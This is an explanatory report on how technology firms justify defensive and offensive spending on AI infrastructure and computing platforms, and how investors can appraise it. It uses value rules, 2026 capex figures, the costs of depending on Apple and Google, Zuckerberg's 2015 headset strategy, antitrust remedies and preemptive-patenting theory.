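# Defensive and offensive spending on AI and computing platforms: how firms justify it and how investors judge it

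## What defensive and offensive platform spending mean

Large technology firms spend on AI models, data centres, headsets and glasses because they hope to earn new profit and fear losing existing profit to a rival that controls the products their customers use. The return on offensive spending is profit above what the firm earns today. The return on defensive spending is the profit the firm would have lost without it. Executives commonly give both reasons for the same budget, and the people who approve the budget or hold shares in the firm have to decide whether it is worth the money.

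A platform is a product, such as a phone operating system or an AI assistant, through which other firms reach their customers on terms set by its owner. For example, a company that reaches its customers through an iPhone app has to accept Apple's rules on payments, data and what the app may do. The app is a complement of the phone, meaning a product that is worth more when used with another. Apple needs apps too, but it can usually manage without any one of them, while few app makers can manage without the iPhone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described this kind of weakness in a 2015 email to colleagues.

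### Capex, cash and time

Much of the spending on AI is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over their expected life, as depreciation, instead of deducting it all from profit when the firm pays. A server that costs 60 and lasts six years reduces cash by 60 at once but profit by 10 a year. Research salaries normally reduce profit in the year the firm pays them, so a headset programme can reduce profit sooner than a data centre of equal cost.

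The assets vary a good deal in how long they last. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years and data centres between seven and 40, according to remarks reproduced in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, and about three quarters of that bought short-lived assets, chiefly processors, according to the Yicai report *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

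Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, and it can be negative even at a very profitable firm. Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of cash from operations for the twelve months to September 2026 and a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion, which implies that it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives. In the last quarter of that period, its operating income was $28.1 billion, at the highest operating margin in its history. Rijo (2026) reported a similar quarter at Alphabet, with $26.2 billion of profit and negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. An investor can infer from a negative figure that the firm is paying now for something it expects later, but not whether the investment is a good one.

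To compare money paid now with money received later, analysts discount it. If a firm's investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk, then 110 next year is worth 100 today, and 100 is its present value. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, give the standard formula for the value of a business:

$$\text{Value today} = \frac{C_1}{1+r} + \frac{C_2}{(1+r)^2} + \dots + \frac{C_N + S}{(1+r)^N}$$

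Here $C_1$ is free cash flow in the first year, $C_2$ in the second, and so on up to year $N$, the last year of the forecast. The discount rate $r$ is the yearly return investors require, given the risk, and $S$ is the terminal value, a lump sum that represents all cash flows after year $N$.

The discount rate can determine whether defensive spending is worthwhile, because the firm often pays years before the threat would have hurt it. Suppose a firm spends 20 a year for five years to prevent a loss of 30 a year in the five years after that. Without discounting, it gains 50. At a discount rate of 10%, the costs have a present value of about 76 and the prevented losses about 71, so the firm ends up slightly worse off. At 5%, defending against the same threat is worthwhile.

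### The value rule

The whole appraisal rests on one subtraction:

Value created = profit with the spending − profit without it − cost of the spending

Both profit figures exclude the cost of the spending, which would otherwise be deducted twice. For a multi-year project, the analyst does the calculation for each year and discounts the results. In terms of Wang and Chen's formula, this means valuing the firm with and without the project and taking the difference.

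A firm that earns 100 a year might spend 20 a year to stay at 100. If its profit would fall to 70 without the spending, the spending creates 100 − 70 − 20 = 10 a year. If its profit would fall only to 95, the spending destroys 15 a year, since 100 − 95 − 20 = −15. In both cases the firm reports that it earned 100, spent 20 and had 80 left, the same as last year, so an investor who looks only for growth will conclude that the 20 bought nothing.

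That investor is wrong if profit would have fallen to 70 without the spending. A prevented loss of 30 is worth as much to shareholders as a gain of 30, so defensive spending is not inherently inferior to spending on growth. It creates value whenever the loss it prevents is larger than its cost, which in this example means whenever profit would otherwise have fallen below 80.

Nobody can observe the no-spend profit once the firm has spent the money. It is a forecast, often made by the people who want the budget. Lowering that forecast by one unit raises the project's estimated value by one unit. Two finance directors could agree on everything else, including what the project costs and how well it will work, and still reach opposite decisions. One who accepts a no-spend profit of 75 will expect a gain of 5 and approve the spending, while one who insists on 85 will expect a loss of 5 and reject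 it.

### One data centre, both purposes

It is tempting to sort assets into the two kinds, with headsets under defence, say, and cloud data centres under growth. This doesn't work, because "defensive" and "offensive" describe where the firm would be without the spending. They are not properties of the asset. The rule makes this plain if it is split at today's profit:

Value created = (profit with the spending − today's profit) + (today's profit − profit without it) − cost

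The first bracket is the offensive return and the second is the defensive one. Suppose the firm earning 100 builds a data centre that costs 20 a year. With it, profit before that cost rises to 115, because the firm sells computing power to new customers. Without it, profit would fall to 90, because existing customers would leave for a rival with better AI. The offensive return is 15 and the defensive return is 10, so the data centre creates 5 a year. Anyone who counts only the growth would compare 15 of new profit with 20 of cost and judge it a failure. If the rival stumbled and no customers would have left, profit without the data centre would be 100, and the same data centre with the same customers would lose 5 a year.

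Amazon justifies its spending on both offensive and defensive grounds. Chief executive Andy Jassy made the offensive argument in October 2026, when he told investors that sales of AWS, the company's cloud computing unit, should grow by about 40% in each of the next two years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). On the same call, he made the defensive argument that Amazon has to invest to keep its leading position (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Both arguments apply to the same chips. Google may be in a similar position. Its cloud revenue has more than doubled in a year, while some investors worry that AI will eat into its search business (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and AI servers can support either business.

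### Necessary, profitable, better than the alternatives

People often conflate the claims that platform spending is necessary, that it is profitable, and that it is better than the alternatives, but each claim needs its own evidence.

If "necessary" means only that profit falls without the spending, then the 20 a year in the example is necessary in both cases, including the one where it leaves the firm 15 worse off. People who call an investment necessary often mean that the firm would not survive without it. If profit without the spending would be near zero, almost any budget looks justified, because the firm could spend 99 a year to protect its 100 and still come out ahead. Anyone who calls spending necessary should therefore estimate what profit would be without it.

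A project is profitable if it creates value above zero, but that isn't enough to approve it, because something cheaper might do most of the same job. For example, the firm described earlier, whose profit would fall to 70, might be able to rent what it needs from another company for 8 a year. It would lose some business because the terms are not perfect, leaving a profit of 90 before rent. Renting would create 90 − 70 − 8 = 12 a year and owning would create 10, so owning would be the wrong choice even though it would prevent a loss and earn a positive return.

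Jassy's remark about keeping the lead is a claim that the spending is necessary. In the passage Fitzgerald quotes, he also told investors "We can fund this plan", which is a claim that Amazon can afford the spending and is not one of the three claims. Amazon's managers also claim that the spending will be profitable. 鲍 reports that they expect it to bring more free cash flow and a strong return on invested capital, which is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital used to earn it. Meta's forecast for Muse, its AI system, is more conditional. Muse is expensive to run today, but Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and then profitable once its revenue is large enough.

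Forecasts like these give one figure the rule needs, profit with the spending. They don't estimate profit without it or compare owning computing power with renting it. Renting is an option even for the largest firms. Amazon lists Meta among the customers that have signed new AWS agreements, so Meta is renting computing power while it builds its own.

### How much the firms are spending

Firms publish capex forecasts, called guidance, and revise them during the year. Fitzgerald's tally for 2026 follows, in billions of dollars.

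| Firm | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The October total is nearly three times what the four firms spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Adding SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI and may spend up to $88 billion, brings the upper end to $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's small cut in October to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so it does not seem to reflect less willingness to spend.

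Spending on this scale is rare. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, studied 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that fewer than six of them accounted for the technology sector's surge in capex. Median capex in their data was about 4% of annual revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, capex was about 54% of revenue at Meta and about 39% at Amazon, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

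The spending has also used up most of the firms' spare cash. Fitzgerald puts the four firms' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

The table measures spending on AI only roughly. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes, and the firms do not all treat leased equipment the same way. Meta's capex figure, for example, includes principal payments on finance leases. No firm could supply a figure for the defensive share of its spending, because that share depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the spending.

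The firms have so far described their 2027 spending only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Gerut puts Alphabet's figure at $300 billion without naming a source. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion for the four firms is likely, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI-related capex to reach the same figure. These are outsiders' estimates, but the firms' own guidance for 2026 would also have looked high a year earlier. Such totals don't prove that the spending is wasteful, and Wang and Chen caution that scale alone doesn't prove it is sustainable either.

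### The order of the appraisal

The steps that follow supply the inputs to the value rule. The first is to estimate the dependence cost, which is the profit a firm loses, or may lose, because a rival owns the platform it relies on. That cost is part of the no-spend baseline, the forecast of the firm's profit if it does not make the investment, which is the second step. The next steps consider the alternatives to ownership and then how rivals would respond. Earlier attempts to own a platform give some idea of the odds of success, which a board can use to value the investment and decide in advance when to stop. The report then covers what people outside the firm can learn from their more limited information, mainly the published accounts and the share price. It then applies every step to Meta's headsets and glasses from 2014 to 2026.

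## Estimate the cost of depending on another firm's platform

A platform owner can reduce a dependent firm's profit in four ways. It can charge commission on the firm's sales, make the firm pay for a prominent position, change rules that the firm's business relies on, or be slow to make its own products work with the firm's. Commissions and payments for position are recorded in company accounts. Rule changes and slow integration mostly deprive the firm of revenue it would otherwise have earned, and those losses are harder to estimate and easier to exaggerate.

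### Commissions

In an internal email, *VR / AR strategy and One*, Zuckerberg (2015) put Google's share of purchases in its app store at 30%, which was also Apple's standard rate. A commission on revenue takes a much larger share of profit. Suppose an app sells subscriptions for 100 and costs 50 to run. It would earn 50 without the commission and 20 with it, so the store takes 60% of the profit. At a 15% commission, it would earn 35.

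Only part of the commission is a dependence cost, because a developer with its own store would still have to process payments, host downloads and deal with fraud. If those tasks cost 5, the dependence cost would be 25 rather than 30. The commission also matters far more to some firms than to others. Fortune (2022) reported that advertising brought in 97% of Meta's revenue in 2021. Advertisers mostly don't buy through an app store, so the 30% rate is a poor guide to Meta's exposure.

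The right to send customers elsewhere to pay is worth little if the platform owner charges a commission on those purchases too. After a US court ordered Apple to let developers link to outside payment pages, Apple charged 27% on purchases made through those links. A developer who also paid a card processor 3% gave up 30% in total, the same as Apple's standard commission.

### Payments for the default position

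Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 under an agreement that made Google the default search engine on Apple's devices. The figure comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta's ruling on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search. In 2021, Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in total. Google owns Android, but it still needs Apple to reach iPhone users.

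Dependence on Apple cost Google the $20 billion in cash. Google presumably stood to lose more than that by refusing to pay, since a firm has no reason to pay $20 billion to protect $15 billion. An analyst measuring Google's exposure needs the size of that potential loss, which they can't determine from the payment.

The payments bought Google more than access to iPhone users. Mehta found that Google's distribution deals had kept rivals from getting the volume of searches they needed to improve. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that he couldn't disagree that the payments had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Some of the $20 billion therefore paid for weaker competition, so the full amount overstates what Google had to pay to reach iPhone users.

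A platform's owner can also depend on a firm that uses it. Google reaches some of its users through Mozilla's Firefox browser, yet a Mozilla executive testified that losing Google's payments could put Firefox out of business. Mozilla has no other customer who would pay as much for that access. When estimating dependence, it helps to ask which firm has the better alternative as well as which one owns the platform.

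### Rule changes

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refused. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results* (2022), Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, described two ways this hurt the company. Meta targeted ads less accurately, so advertisers had to spend more to win each customer. Advertisers also found it harder to tell whether their ads had worked.

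Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" in revenue that year, according to the call transcript released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). That is about 8.5% of Meta's 2021 revenue of nearly $118 billion. Wehner said that Meta couldn't be precise and had a range of estimates.

Susan Li, then Meta's vice president of finance, explained the method in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Follow Up Call* (2022). Meta modelled its revenue twice, with the data it could use before Apple's change and with the data it could use afterwards, and compared the results. As with the value rule, one figure, Meta's 2022 revenue under the old rules, could only be a forecast. Li conceded that it was hard to separate the effects on demand perfectly, as advertisers were also coping with inflation and supply shortages.

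Meta had a reason to blame Apple. On the same day, its executives told investors that TikTok was taking people's time and that Meta's own users were moving to short videos, which carried fewer advertisements. Wehner pointed out that Google had reported strong e-commerce advertising, where Meta had slowed, and that Apple's prompts applied to apps but not to browsers. This outside evidence fits his account, but search advertising might have held up better anyway, because people who search for a product have already told Google what they want. Wehner also suggested that Apple had an incentive to favour Google because Google paid it billions of dollars a year. The payments show a possible motive, but they don't show that Apple acted on it.

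To convert lost revenue into lost profit, an analyst has to estimate which costs would have fallen too. Meta's apps business had an operating margin of 48% in the last quarter of 2021. If its costs had fallen in proportion to revenue, losing $10 billion of revenue would have reduced profit by $4.8 billion. But servers cost the same to run when the advertisements they deliver sell for less, so the loss of profit was probably much closer to $10 billion.

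Meta would have had some of its data problems even if it had owned the phone platform. Its executives expected European regulators to restrict targeting too, and owning a platform doesn't protect a firm from privacy regulators. The cost of dependence should therefore include only the loss that Apple caused.

Growth rates can also mislead an outsider. Apple's rules began to hurt Meta seriously in the second half of 2021, so Wehner expected them to slow growth most in the first half of 2022. After that, Meta would be comparing its results with a period that already included the loss, so its growth rate could recover even while it kept losing the same amount of money.

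### Slow or refused integration

Zuckerberg thought that a hostile platform owner would probably do its damage quietly. He wrote that it "would just never prioritize improving our integrations," rather than announce that it had stopped supporting Facebook's products. Such damage produces no invoice and often breaks no rule, which may be why good figures are scarce. One rough way to estimate it is to compare how long the dependent firm waits for a feature with how long the platform owner's own products wait. If a feature would earn 2 a month and arrives nine months late, the delay costs 18. But some delays are ordinary engineering delays that the dependent firm is likely to call sabotage.

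A platform owner can also refuse access suddenly. Road to VR's *Leaked Zuckerberg Email Reveals Facebook’s XR Strategy* (2019) reports that Apple blocked Facebook's internal iPhone apps in early 2019 after learning that Facebook had used Apple's platform in ways Apple forbids. Because Facebook had broken the rules, this isn't a clear example of a platform owner abusing its position.

### Hold-up, and what ownership does about it

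A dependent firm is in most danger after it has committed money to a platform. The economist Oliver Williamson made this point about any investment that is worth much more inside one business relationship than outside it. Suppose a firm spends 60 to adapt its software to another company's headset and expects to earn 100. The adapted software is useless on other devices. Once the firm has spent the 60, the headset maker can demand 80 of the 100. The firm will agree, because keeping 20 is better than nothing, and will lose 40 overall.

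This is called hold-up, which means worsening a partner's terms after the partner has made investments it cannot use elsewhere. Hold-up can do harm even if it never happens, because a firm that expects it will not spend the 60, and the two companies together will miss a gain of 40. They could sign a contract first, but no contract can set terms for every feature that somebody might invent in the next ten years.

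Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in a 1986 paper, and Hart and John Moore, in a 1990 paper, developed a theory in which the owner of an asset is whoever has the right to decide everything about its use that the contract leaves open. Nobody can threaten to withhold the asset from its owner, so the owner has more reason to invest in ideas that depend on it. The other party has less reason to invest in such ideas because it can lose access to the asset.

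Suppose an app company and the team that runs a platform each have an idea that would cost 6 and add 10 to profit. Both ideas need the platform, and the two sides would evenly split any gain that required them both to agree. If the app company owns the platform, it keeps all 10 from its own idea, so it goes ahead and gains 4 after costs. The platform team would get only 5 from an idea that costs it 6, so it drops the idea. If the platform team owns the platform, it pursues its idea and the app company drops its own. Buying the platform therefore gives the app company an incentive to invest but removes the team's. If the team's idea would have added 11, the purchase would replace a net gain of 5 with a net gain of 4, leaving the two sides together 1 worse off.

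Companies can reduce this loss of effort with bonuses and shares, and a team may work hard for reasons other than money. Still, a board paper that lists the end of hold-up as a benefit should also include the effort that other people will stop making. Outside developers may also do less if they fear hold-up by the new owner, as the buyer feared it from the old one.

### What Zuckerberg wanted in 2015

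Zuckerberg sent his email on 22 June 2015, about a year after Facebook (now Meta) bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion. He expected that in about ten years virtual and augmented reality would become the next major computing platform after mobile, and he gave three business goals for investing in them.

Zuckerberg thought Facebook was vulnerable because Google and Apple owned the main phone platforms, and his strategic goal was to escape that position. The brand goal was to make Facebook look more innovative, mainly so that it could recruit better engineers. The financial goal was to earn money from apps and from services such as an app store, payments, advertising and a market for avatars. He expected much less from hardware, which he thought had little lasting business value on its own. The strategic goal is defensive, the financial goal is offensive, and the brand goal could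 be either, depending on whether the engineers help to protect Facebook's existing profit or add to it.

Zuckerberg claimed that Facebook had to build both a major platform and the key apps. Building only the apps would leave it in its current position, and building only the platform might leave it in a worse one. He didn't say why, but a platform without popular apps would have cost a great deal and attracted few users. If he was right, Facebook had to pay for both parts, and the strategy would succeed only if both worked. If each part independently had a 50% chance of working, the strategy would have a 25% chance.

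He also wanted the next platform to arrive sooner, because Facebook would depend on Apple and Google for as long as phones dominated. This was partly why he bought companies early instead of waiting until the technology was less risky. The benefit can be estimated. If dependence costs 10 a year and headsets will replace phones in ten years, bringing the change forward by two years saves 10 in the ninth year and 10 in the tenth. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth about 8 today. But Facebook would get them only if it controlled the new platform. If Apple or Google won the headset market, Facebook would have spent money to speed up a change that left it still dependent on another firm.

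It is less clear what Zuckerberg thought Facebook had to own. He wrote that building a fully independent operating system should not be its main strategy. He wanted Facebook's identity, store and payment services to run on everyone's devices, including Apple's and Google's, but he expected the owners of operating systems to try to push those services out. That plan would have left Facebook open to some of the treatment it already feared on phones.

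His answer was to buy Unity, whose game engine developers use to build games and many virtual-reality apps. He thought owning Unity would improve its integration with Facebook's headsets, help spread Facebook's services among developers, and give Facebook leverage over other platform owners, whose developers relied on Unity. He admitted that this leverage wouldn't persuade Apple to allow a Facebook app store. In terms of hold-up theory, he wanted to be able to do to other platform owners a mild version of what he feared they would do to Facebook. He wrote that Facebook would not reject rival platforms outright but would have "options for how deeply we support them". The purchase would have given Google or Microsoft good reason to help a competing engine.

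He then made a purely defensive argument. If a hostile company bought Unity, Facebook might be shut out of the market, and he thought the purchase was "likely worth the cost just to mitigate this risk". This is an argument for insurance, but he didn't give the probability of a hostile purchase or the loss that would follow, and both are needed to evaluate it. Suppose Unity costs $3 billion and is worth $2 billion as a business, so the protection costs $1 billion. If a hostile owner would cost Facebook $20 billion, the insurance is worth buying when the chance of a hostile purchase is above 5%. If Unity is worth nothing as a business, the chance has to be above 15%.

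Zuckerberg argued for buying Unity without estimating these numbers. He wrote that the purchase would improve Facebook's chances, that it was "a clear call to do everything we can", and that the company could afford it. Almost any acquisition could be justified this way at a company as rich as Facebook.

Facebook didn't buy Unity. Meta told investors that in December 2021 it released its avatar software to all Unity developers working on its headsets and on Windows-based virtual-reality systems. Zuckerberg had said that avatars were among the services Facebook could integrate best by owning the engine, so the release weakens his claim that good integration required ownership. It is little evidence for or against the insurance argument, because the hostile purchase he feared didn't happen in those years, and insurance can be worth buying even if the loss never occurs.

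### Putting a value on the loss

A loss that continues for ever has a simple present value, which is the yearly loss divided by the discount rate. A loss of 10 a year at 10% is worth 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100. If there is a chance that regulation or a workaround will reduce the loss, the formula becomes

$$\text{Value of the loss} = \frac{L}{r}\,(1 - p\,s)$$

where $L$ is the yearly loss, $r$ the discount rate, $p$ the probability of relief and $s$ the share of the loss that the relief removes. With an even chance of halving the loss, the value is 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 75.

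The formula assumes that the loss starts now and that any relief is immediate and permanent. Changing those assumptions makes a large difference:

| Assumption about a loss of 10 a year | Present value at 10% |
|---|---|
| Starts now and lasts for ever | 100 |
| Even chance of halving at once | 75 |
| Even chance of halving after five years | 84 |
| Certain, but starts only after five years | 62 |
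| Even chance that it never happens at all | 50 |

On the second line, a project certain to remove the whole loss at once would have a defensive value of up to 75. A project that might fail, or that removes only part of the loss, is worth less.

Meta's estimate gives an idea of how large this cost can be. If Apple's rules permanently reduced Meta's yearly pre-tax profit by $4.8 billion to $10 billion, the loss would be worth $48 billion to $100 billion at a 10% discount rate. An even chance of halving the loss would lower its expected value to between $36 billion and $75 billion. It is doubtful that the loss would be permanent, because Meta was already rebuilding its advertising systems to work with less data, which Sandberg called a multiyear effort. The estimate should also include the cost of that work.

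The share $s$ has to apply to the whole loss, because progress on one part can overstate the recovery. By early 2022, Meta had closed about half of one gap in the sales it reported to advertisers. But Li told analysts that this gap affected only a very small part of revenue and that large problems with targeting and measurement remained.

The investment also has to prevent the loss that the firm estimated. Reality Labs, Meta's headset and glasses division, had an operating loss of $10.2 billion in 2021, close to the revenue that Meta expected to lose to Apple's rules in 2022. But a headset doesn't restore Meta's access to data on iPhones, so it can reduce the lost revenue only to the extent that people stop using the phones.

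### How courts and new laws change the estimate

Commissions are the easiest channel for a court to reduce. In April 2025, a US judge held Apple in contempt over its charges on outside payments, and an appeals court later upheld the contempt finding. In 2026, Apple proposed a 15% commission to try to comply with an order to reduce its charges, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. For a developer that had been paying 30%, a lasting move to 15% would be the halving in the formula. The lower rate may not last, because Apple has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the contempt ruling, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. A developer who sees a 60% chance of keeping the lower rate should value a loss of 10 a year at 70, compared with 50 if they treat the matter as settled.

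Relief also varies by country. The European Union's Digital Markets Act and a Japanese law that took full effect in December 2025 both require Apple and Google to allow rival app stores and other payment methods. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. A firm that earns 30% of its app revenue in Europe should apply the European relief only to that 30%.

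The right to enter a platform doesn't guarantee that customers will find the entrant. A US court has ordered Google to open its app store to rival stores. Law360's *Epic Says Google Wants To Hide Rival App Stores In Search* describes a later dispute between Google and Epic Games, which brought the case, over whether the rivals must appear in search results or Google can put them on a separate page. If Google can use a separate page, an entrant may pay less in commissions but lose more through poor integration, and an analyst who lowers only the commission estimate will underestimate the total cost.

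In the search case, Mehta barred exclusive deals but let Google keep paying for default placement. He feared that banning the payments would hurt phone makers, browser developers and consumers, and might even help Google in the short term. He reasoned that Apple would probably keep the best search engine as its default, and Google would no longer have to pay for it. A ban would benefit Google if it lost less profit on searches than it saved in payments. The plaintiffs' economist estimated that 31% of searches could move to rivals, but Mehta found this too speculative. He also thought that well-funded AI companies were now better placed to compete with Google, and said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

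The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) limits default agreements to one year. Google can't make payment for the default on one Apple device or feature depend on getting the default on another, and Apple must be free to promote rival search engines and AI products. This makes the $20 billion a less reliable guide to Google's future costs. The default is worth less to Google if Apple can promote competitors beside it, but Apple can now ask for new terms every year, and AI companies may bid against Google. Because the judgment also covers Google's AI assistant, rival assistant makers have less reason to fear that Google will buy every good position on other firms' devices. This weakens the defensive case for building their own devices.

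Eugene Kimmelman, in a paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, criticises the Google search remedies decision for leaving in place the payments central to the monopoly. Antitrust enforcers have asked the appeals court to reverse that part of the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Until the court rules, an estimate should give some weight to a ban on the payments, to the present terms and to a return to the old ones.

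These cases help a firm in Meta's position much less. The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over how it applied its tracking rules, but did not object to the rules' aim or order Apple to drop them. Someone estimating Meta's loss therefore has less reason to assume relief from the courts than someone estimating a game developer's commissions, and has to rely more on Meta's own workarounds.

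## Forecast what happens if the firm does not spend

A firm can lose money because it depends on a rival's platform, because its customers leave for a better product, or because a small supplier grows into a competitor. The no-spend baseline has to allow for all of these losses.

Small exaggerations in this forecast compound because managers usually multiply several guesses to get the expected loss. Suppose a threat has a 40% chance of arriving and would cost the firm 40 a year for four years. The expected loss is 0.4 × 40 × 4 = 64. A manager who raises each guess by a quarter, to 50%, 50 a year and five years, gets 125. None of the higher guesses looks outrageous, but together they almost double the expected loss, and with it the budget the manager can justify.

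### Why the forecast is often too dark

Managers who want a budget may have to persuade colleagues who would rather not change anything. According to *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*, a paper on conflict inside established firms, organisations may be reluctant to transform themselves unless their survival depends on it. If so, a manager who expects the spending to prevent a 15% fall in profit has a reason to call the threat existential, because colleagues might reject a project that was merely worthwhile.

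Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation gives such a manager a ready-made story. His 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* explained how respected, well-managed companies can fail when a new technology arrives, and executives can tell that story about almost any new product. Researchers have seldom tested the theory, according to *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Christensen himself complained that people twist it to justify what they already wanted to do. The famous cases are also a biased sample. Many managers know about Blockbuster, the video rental chain that moved online too slowly and went bankrupt in 2010, but companies that ignored a fashionable threat and lost nothing don't become case studies.

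A realistic baseline also includes what the firm would do without this investment, such as cutting prices, improving its products or making a later switch to the new technology, and what those steps would cost. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which an established firm that can't respond at first can switch later and coexist with the newcomer.

Managers can also make the baseline too optimistic. A manager who runs the threatened product may not want to admit that it is in decline. Economists' answers about when an established firm has good reason to hold back or to spend heavily depend mostly on what they assume about its baseline.

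### When the old profit is safe

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as its profit if it innovates minus its profit if it does not. The value rule uses the same subtraction and then subtracts the cost of the spending.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow used this subtraction to compare a monopolist with a firm that had no profit to lose. Suppose a firm already in the market, the incumbent, earns 100 a year and could earn 110 with a new technology. It would gain only 10, because the new profit replaces the old. An entrant that took the whole market with the same technology would gain 110, because it earns nothing now. If the technology costs 50 a year, the entrant will develop it and the incumbent won't. The incumbent's weaker incentive is called the replacement effect.

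The incumbent is right to refuse to pay 50 for a gain of 10 if its existing 100 is safe. Arrow assumed it was safe, since his monopolist faced no competition, even from the new technology. But if the entrant in the example goes ahead, the incumbent loses the whole 100, so its baseline is zero, not 100. Before refusing, the incumbent should therefore ask whether anyone else is likely to make the investment.

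Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make an existing product. With new products, an incumbent may have a stronger incentive than an entrant even if its old profit is safe, because it can sell the old and new products to different customers. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 from the old product and would earn 130 from selling both. It would gain 30, while an entrant selling only the new product against it would gain 25. In one model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist has more reason to innovate than an outside competitor exactly when the new product is better than the old one. Gilbert points out that the entrant's advantage is clearer when the new product makes the old one obsolete. A phone maker should therefore worry less about replacing its own profit if people will use its glasses alongside a phone than if they will use them instead of one.

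### When a rival could get there first

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the incumbent is safe from entry in a 1982 paper. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant bid for a patent on a new technology, and the higher bidder is certain to win it. Suppose the incumbent keeps earning 100 if it wins, but each firm earns 40 if the entrant wins. The incumbent will pay up to 100 − 40 = 60. The entrant, which earns nothing without the patent, will pay up to 40. The incumbent's stronger incentive is called the efficiency effect.

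The incumbent's spending here is entirely defensive, because its profit before the cost of the patent stays at 100 whether or not it uses the technology.

The incumbent outbids the entrant whenever

$$\pi_M - \pi_I > \pi_E, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \pi_M > \pi_I + \pi_E$$

where $\pi_M$ is the profit of a single monopolist, and $\pi_I$ and $\pi_E$ are the profits of the incumbent and the entrant when they compete. In the example, 100 is greater than 40 + 40. The condition usually holds when two firms sell similar products to the same customers, because they cut prices to compete.

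It can fail when the entrant brings in new customers. If each firm would earn 60, the incumbent would pay only 40 to keep the entrant out, and the entrant would pay 60 to get in. The entrant is bigger than in the first example but harms the incumbent less. A forecast of a rival's size is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of the incumbent's losses.

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent can also protect itself completely by buying one patent, which is rarely possible with platforms. Suppose two technologies each have an independent 50% chance of producing a competitor, and that facing one competitor or both would cost the incumbent 60. Securing one of the technologies reduces the chance of facing any competitor from 75% to 50%, which is worth 0.25 × 60 = 15, a quarter of what the incumbent would pay in the original model. An incumbent that already has competitors also has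 less to protect. Gilbert cites a result by John Vickers that when several similar firms share a market and an innovation cuts costs only slightly, a newcomer will pay more for it than any of them.

Some evidence suggests that the efficiency effect operates outside these models. Ceccagnoli (2009), in *Appropriability, Preemption, and Firm Performance*, combined a survey of research managers with stock-market data on up to 330 US manufacturers. Investors valued research more highly at firms that patented substitutes for their own technology before a rival could, if those firms had market power and faced a threat of entry. The benefit was smaller in industries where innovations tended to make older technology obsolete. This pattern fits the theory, although data from a single period can't establish that the patents caused the higher valuations.

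### When the rival would sell, or might fail

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on the winner being unable to sell the patent afterwards. If the entrant won it, the two firms would earn 80 between them by competing, but one firm holding both technologies would earn 100, so they could gain 20 by making a deal. If they split the 20 evenly, each would end up with 50. The incumbent would therefore pay only 100 − 50 = 50 to win the patent, the same as the entrant.

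The bids are equal no matter how the firms split the gain. If the entrant kept all 20, for example, the incumbent would end up with 40 and the entrant with 60, so each would bid 60. The incumbent's advantage disappears, and the firm that can develop the technology more cheaply wins.

For the incumbent's board, the prospect of an even split raises the baseline from 40 to 50. A board paper that omits this prospect overstates the loss by 10. But 40 is sometimes the right figure, because competition authorities may block a purchase that would restore a monopoly, or a rival that hopes to own the next platform may refuse to sell.

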